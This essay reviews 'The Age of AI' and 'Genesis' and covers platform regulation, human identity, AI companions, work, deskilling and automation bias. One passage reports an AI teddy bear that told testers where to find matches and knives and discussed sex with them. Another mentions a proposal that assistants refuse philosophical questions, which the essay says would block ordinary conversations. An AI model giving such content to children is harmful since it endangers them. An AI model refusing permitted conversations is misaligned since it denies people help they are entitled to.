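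In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that people in the EU had seen billions of times. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. The Commission preliminarily finds that Meta misjudged the risk and did too little to find the fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, even though the problem had stayed much the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports. It suggests that Meta verify advertisers, make scams easier to report and exchange warnings with banks. Meta can inspect the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

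These cases suggest that a region without its own global platforms can still regulate foreign ones, because the companies want its customers. But the process is slow. The Commission opened its Meta investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. A fine also does not prove that anything has changed for users.

Enforcement also brings in the platform's home government. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* records that after the fine, X called for the EU to be disbanded and the Trump administration criticised the decision. A government that wants to protect its companies can apply political pressure long before it considers cutting off a service. Schmidt concentrates on cutting off services and says little about political pressure, which is easier to use and probably more common.

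### Are platform companies like states?

Huttenlocher told Thought Economics that platforms often have more users than all but the largest countries have people. Their owners regulate expression, commerce and trade, which is much of what people formed nation states to do, so he considers them international actors "comparable to nation states". But he is very sceptical that they will replace states, as some cryptocurrency enthusiasts hope, because people rely on a physical community for defence, food, energy and healthcare, and governments are far better placed to provide these. Human identity is also tied to place, and he thinks the groups that form on platforms add to local identities rather than displace them.

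The evidence so far supports his scepticism. India could ban TikTok, and the United States could force ByteDance to give up its majority stake. User numbers also make platforms look more like states than they are, because a platform can suspend an account but cannot tax or imprison anyone, and users can leave more easily than citizens can emigrate. "The Age of AI" uses the Dutch East India Company, and the exchange that traded its shares, as an example of positive network effects. That company kept an army, signed treaties and governed territory, and no platform company comes close to having such powers.

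However, a platform can weaken a state without replacing it. A city that issues flood warnings and books vaccinations through a foreign company's app still provides those services, but it lets the company set some of the terms. Huttenlocher's distinction between local needs and online groups is less helpful in such cases.

### Too important to regulate?

Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman see a political purpose in the book's account of platforms. Whittaker was faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and Suchman is an anthropologist of technology. In their 2021 review for The American Prospect, they argue that the book makes the big companies seem "too important" to the United States for its government to regulate them or break them up. They say it does this by treating the companies' AI and computing power as critical national infrastructure, proposing solutions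 that would enrich them, and portraying government as poorly equipped to oversee them. They also reject the book's premise that AI is inevitable.

The book's authors had a large stake in its subject. Schmidt had run Google and chaired a national commission that recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI in March 2021. Whittaker and Suchman calculate that most of the book's examples come from Google, its parent company or firms it bought. Huttenlocher's college at MIT began with a $350 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder of the investment group Blackstone. Whittaker and Suchman's review leaves out a more direct interest, Huttenlocher's seat on the board of Amazon, which is itself a network platform.

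These interests are a reason to check the argument closely, but they do not make it wrong. The critics' charge about breaking companies up is better supported than their claim that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher oppose all regulation. Schmidt says antitrust may conflict with American strategic leadership, yet he also argues that a few dominant providers hold dangerous influence. If so, more providers would reduce the danger, and antitrust could serve security as well as hinder it. The claim about regulation goes too far. Huttenlocher wants audits of AI systems, and in 2023 Schmidt and Haidt proposed making platforms liable for some of what they promote. But in the same year Schmidt also said that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave it to the industry, according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023).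 That remark fits the critics' description better than anything they quote from the book.

On the timing of regulation, Huttenlocher told Thought Economics that Western countries are the most likely to regulate early, and that if they fall behind, the technology the world depends on will reflect other countries' values. He wants a "delicate balance" between building values into AI and constraining it too much. As a precedent he cites recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different sources, which many countries wanted to ban before it transformed medicine. This history supports him less than he suggests. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976. The field then flourished under these early rules, which is evidence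 against a ban but also against waiting to regulate.

Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had ridiculed the EU's draft AI law because it would "effectively kill the AI industry in Europe". At a POLITICO conference, he had singled out its transparency requirements as very harmful, according to Techzine's *Ex-Google CEO says EU's AI bill is a big setback for Europe*. His concern has some basis, because a law that demanded a full explanation of every output would rule out many useful learned systems that are opaque. But a law can ask for less, such as test results, records of the training data or access for auditors. The EU adopted a revised law in 2024, so nobody can test his prediction about the draft.

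Schmidt's own explanation for Europe's weakness also complicates the complaint. In 2022 he blamed separate national regulatory systems, and a single European law can reduce that obstacle even while it adds duties. By February 2026 he was warning that Europe risked depending on the United States or China for AI, according to Capacity's *Ex-Google CEO warns Europe risks AI dependence on US and China* (2026). He proposed large, immediate investment in computing infrastructure and open-source models, which Europe could make without giving up its power to regulate.

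## How would AI change people's work, relationships and power to choose?

The sixth chapter of "The Age of AI" turns from countries that depend on foreign platforms to individuals who depend on AI. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher posed its main question in a 2021 essay for The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that the maxim of the Age of Reason has been "I think, therefore I am" for 300 years, and asked, "if AI 'thinks,' what are we?" According to Thomas Hemphill's review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, they answer that definitions of the human role, aspiration and fulfilment will change, and that this will unsettle people who are used to having a monopoly on complex intelligence and to exercising agency, the ability to form judgements and act on them without deferring to a machine.

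This answer mixes the psychological claim that people will see themselves differently with the philosophical claim that what makes humans distinctive has changed. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Are people the beings that reason?

As Williams puts the psychological claim in his review, earlier technologies changed how people perform tasks, while AI changes how they see themselves as contributors to society. Some experimental evidence supports a version of this claim. In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) had some people read about advances in AI and others read about trees, then asked everyone how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave more weight to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as morality, personality and relationships. They answered right after reading a single article, so it is unknown whether the effect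 lasts. Still, the result suggests that people respond to advances in AI by changing their idea of what makes someone human, which is a milder reaction than losing their sense of who they are.

The philosophical claim needs two premises: that reason is what sets people apart, and that AI now reasons. TechTalks' *Wisdom beyond AI doom and acceleration* rejects both. It describes machine learning as pattern-finding and denies that even large language models can reason. That denial now looks wrong, because Claude did much of the work on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that work was reasoning by any standard people apply to mathematicians. The essay makes a much stronger case against the first premise. David Hume thought reason served the passions, and Martin Heidegger thought that defining people as reasoning minds left out most of their existence. On either view, a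 machine that reasons shares one human ability but doesn't change the rest of a person's life.

Descartes's maxim also gives little support to *The Age of AI*. A thinker can use it to establish that he exists, but not whether anything else thinks. Descartes did argue separately, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), that humans are distinctive because a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. Chatbots now do this, so one traditional boundary between people and machines no longer holds. But being distinctive depends on a comparison. The tallest child in a class stops being the tallest when a taller one joins, but stays the same height. Similarly, AI has changed which abilities are unique to people, but it does not follow that it has changed what people are.

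In 2023 the authors offered a replacement definition in their second essay for The Wall Street Journal, asking schools and professions to preserve a vision of humans as "uniquely capable of rendering holistic judgments". This has the same weakness as the earlier definition, because it bases human identity on something machines cannot yet do. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that people will need a new understanding of themselves once "we're no longer the top thinkers". But most people already have a sense of identity without being the top thinkers even in their own town.

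### Companions for the young and the old

In The Atlantic in 2019, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worried that digital assistants could lead people to feel emotions towards AI that "it is incapable of reciprocating". They also thought that in many parts of the world, digital companions might replace parents, friends and teachers as children's main source of company and knowledge. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt gave the example of a toy bear that becomes a child's best friend and then learns something false, or something the parents do not allow.

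Such a bear went on sale within four years. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. In longer conversations, the bear told testers where to find matches and knives, and it discussed sex. The manufacturer suspended sales. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Of those users, 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, though 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

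It is harder to establish whether AI companions make people lonelier. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that a short conversation with one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 adults to use a chatbot every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had.

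The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study cannot show how they would have fared without one. The findings of the two studies can both be true if a companion brings relief in the moment and heavy use either causes isolation or is a sign of it. Neither study tested children, whom "The Age of AI" presents as the greatest concern.

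The other case in the 2021 essay is a nursing-home resident whose AI reminds her to take her medicine, calls paramedics if she falls and keeps her company. The essay raises the question of whether her family can visit less, and whether they should. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (Robinson et al., 2013), some of 40 residents of a New Zealand care home had regular sessions with a robotic seal that responds to touch. After twelve weeks, their loneliness had fallen compared with that of residents who had the usual activities. This is a good reason to offer the seal but not to visit less, because the trial compared the robot with bus trips and similar outings rather than with family visits. Even if a machine matched a visit perfectly, the question of whether the family should visit less would remain, since relatives visit partly out of love and duty, and they would still have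 those reasons if the resident were content.

### Jobs, and what else work provides

According to Hemphill, "The Age of AI" warns that by transforming work, AI may threaten many people's identity and fulfilment as well as their income. Joshua Huminski complains in Diplomatic Courier that the book only briefly addresses economic disruption, even though AI could affect lawyers, doctors and bankers as well as low-skilled workers.

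Five years later, the disruption is visible mainly among the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Neither result proves that AI is the cause, since interest rates rose over the same period and may have hurt some exposed industries more. But the pattern is what one would expect if employers were keeping experienced staff and giving AI the tasks that beginners used to learn on.

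These figures count jobs, but the book's claim is about what jobs mean to people. When the textile factory that employed most of the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied how people there lived without work. The villagers did less with their time even though they had far more of it free. Library borrowing fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a structure for the day, company, status and a shared purpose, and that unemployment benefit replaces none of these.

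AI can also change the meaning of a job that someone keeps. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 3,500 people on office tasks such as writing emails and brainstorming. Those who used ChatGPT produced better work. When they moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. These were short online tasks rather than work people had built careers on, so the finding is suggestive at best. Still, the experiments measured an effect that worried the book's authors and that employment statistics would not show.

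### Who does the final thinking?

Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that his "deepest concern" was what AI would do to judgement. He said great discoveries often came from people who had struggled with a problem for years and worked through improbable alternatives. If AI made knowledge immediately available, he argued, people would be tempted to let it do "the conceptual final thinking", and the qualities that produced quantum mechanics would be lost. He wanted people to stay self-reliant enough to be at least equal partners with AI, but admitted he did not know how to achieve this.

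Kumar, a psychologist, asks in his review whether people have already lost the ability to read maps. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured a possible loss of skill among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

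The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall, and the margin of error puts the fall anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have stopped looking as hard, which they could presumably reverse.

Spotting a growth is very different from inventing quantum mechanics. Kissinger fears that people will never learn to think a problem through, and schools offer better evidence on that. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students received different kinds of help in mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that they all sat unaided. A version that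 gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This suggests that the harm depends on the chatbot's design, which is a more hopeful view than Kissinger's.

In 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked when doctors would "no longer feel comfortable questioning" their software. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) provides some evidence. In the study, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had proposed in 2019 that human involvement be required in reading X-rays, but a doctor who adopts four out of five wrong suggestions would meet that requirement and still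 protect very few patients.

### Decisions without reasons

People can also lose agency when others defer to a machine in decisions about them. Rotenberg, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, says "The Age of AI" argues that people should accept, without explanation, an AI's decision to deny them credit or a job interview, or its verdict that their research is not worth pursuing. If so, the book recommends the obedience that its authors warned against two years later.

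The charge is probably unfair. Rotenberg paraphrases here instead of quoting, and Hemphill's summary of the same chapter reads as if the authors are predicting a change they regret. By his account, they expect that more and more people will not understand why AI does what it does and will lose some of their sense of autonomy as a result. They want societies to decide when people must be told that they are dealing with AI, what powers people have when they do, and which uses to forbid. They would keep core government decisions in human hands. Rotenberg also quotes the authors as saying that failing to apply a superior AI may come to look perverse or negligent, but he omits an important qualification, "at least as an adjunct to humans". Whittaker and Suchman, who are no friendlier to the book, include those words when they quote the same sentence in The American Prospect.

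Even as a prediction, the claim overstates how inevitable unexplained decisions are. US law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons, or to say how to get them, and makes no exception for complicated models. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough.

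A lender can meet such a duty without understanding every number inside its model. Suppose the model rejects an applicant who owes $9,000 on credit cards. The lender can rerun the application, changing one detail at a time, and may find that the model would have approved the loan if the debt had been $5,000. The applicant then knows what to do next, but the result doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Several different changes might each have reversed the decision, so the lender can report whichever is least embarrassing.

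Huminski points out that software screens candidates for US government jobs by keyword, and asks how anyone could detect bias except by testing the outcomes. Such testing does reveal bias. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three language models rank résumés that were identical except for the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons. A regulator could act on that figure, but a rejected applicant would still not know why they lost the interview.

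### The middle course and the commission

*The Age of AI* generally recommends avoiding two extremes, "either deferring to AI or resisting it", and shaping AI with human values, including dignity and moral agency. Hemphill reports that the last chapter instead presents three options, which are confining AI, partnering with it or deferring to it. John Sutherlin, reviewing the book for *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2023, quotes its call for governments, universities and companies to set limits and asks, "How?" Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had offered some specific ideas in 2019, including auditing AI systems and having digital assistants refuse to answer philosophical questions. Such refusals would now rule out many ordinary conversations with chatbots.

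The practical advantages of partnership between people and AI are less certain than *The Age of AI* suggests. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, which is consistent with the book, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them helped where people were stronger than the AI, but tended to make results worse where the AI was stronger. The experiments predate today's models, which are stronger than people far more often.

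This matters for the middle course, because a human check that lowers accuracy needs some other justification. There are good ones, such as that a judge or a minister can be questioned and removed from office, and people may reasonably want someone who can be held responsible to decide whether they go to prison. But these arguments are about legitimacy, and they apply to some decisions much more than others. They are weaker in medicine, for example, because few patients would accept a worse diagnosis for the sake of a doctor's moral agency.

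To work out such questions, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher called in 2021 for a US government commission of thinkers from many fields. Its purpose varies between their texts. In The Wall Street Journal, the proposal follows a list of questions about friendship, old age and creativity. In the book, according to Hemphill, the commission would both keep the United States "intellectually and strategically competitive" and raise awareness of AI's cultural effects. *Can Academics Help Build a Partnership Between Humans and AI?* (McCully, 2022) mentions only competitiveness. The two aims conflict, because a body responsible for keeping ahead of China would find it awkward to recommend restricting a profitable use of AI that was bad for children. A 2023 House bill proposed a 20-member national AI commission, but that Congress ended without passing it.

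### Is the advance inevitable?

The middle course rules out refusing AI because, as Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in 2019, "This revolution is unstoppable." They argued that anyone who tried to halt it would leave the future to bolder people. By 2021 they had added that AI's destination is not inevitable. Huttenlocher told Zewe much the same in 2022, saying that advances "are going to happen" but where they lead "is up to us".

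Whittaker and Suchman argue that the public can choose whether AI is developed and widely adopted, and that the book repeats the word "inevitable" because this choice threatens companies' revenue. They point to campaigns against facial recognition and the surveillance of workers. Rotenberg calls the book's position technological determinism, which assumes an outcome that people could otherwise contest. He thinks the book favors adapting society to AI, when AI should adapt to society. That last criticism is hard to reconcile with the book's line "We must shape it with our values." The Gospel Coalition's reviewer quotes this line but also finds the book's outlook fatalistic.

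The two sides are partly talking about different things. "The Age of AI" makes an argument that applies to research, which is that if one country stops and its rivals continue, the technology arrives anyway. This makes it hard for a country to stop alone, but it does not show that rivals could never agree to stop together. Most countries prohibit editing heritable human genes, and after He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison. AI is a harder case because it earns far more money and a laboratory can train a model without anyone outside noticing. Calling AI "difficult to stop" would be accurate and would have left the question open for the commission to examine.

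Whittaker and Suchman's examples concern the use of AI, where refusal plainly works. In 2019 San Francisco barred its departments from using facial recognition, and since February 2025 the EU has banned most AI that infers employees' emotions at work. *The Age of AI* compares people who reject AI to the Amish and the Mennonites, presumably to show how much they would have to give up. But the comparison helps the book's critics, because many Amish communities follow something quite close to the middle course. They judge technologies one at a time, and some keep a shared telephone in an outdoor hut so that it does not interrupt family life.

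### "Genesis" and rule by machine

*The Age of AI* considers how individuals will cope with AI. *Genesis* (2024), which Kissinger and Schmidt wrote with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and without Huttenlocher, goes further and considers whether AI might rule them. One chapter opens with the Aztecs, who seem to have taken the Spanish conquistadors for gods and whose emperor accepted their advice before becoming their hostage. Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing of *Genesis* and finished the last chapter a week before he died, according to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*.

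Schmidt discussed the book in Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). He fears that people will either turn AI into a religion or go to war against it. He rejects the idea of AI as a philosopher-king, an absolute ruler that would follow a written constitution more faithfully than any human, partly because someone would have to write the constitution and partly because societies depend on compromise and tolerate some mistakes. People would revolt against a perfect computer that told them what to do, he says. The experiments with radiologists and chatbots suggest that people may instead go along with the machine because its advice is usually good and checking it is tiring.
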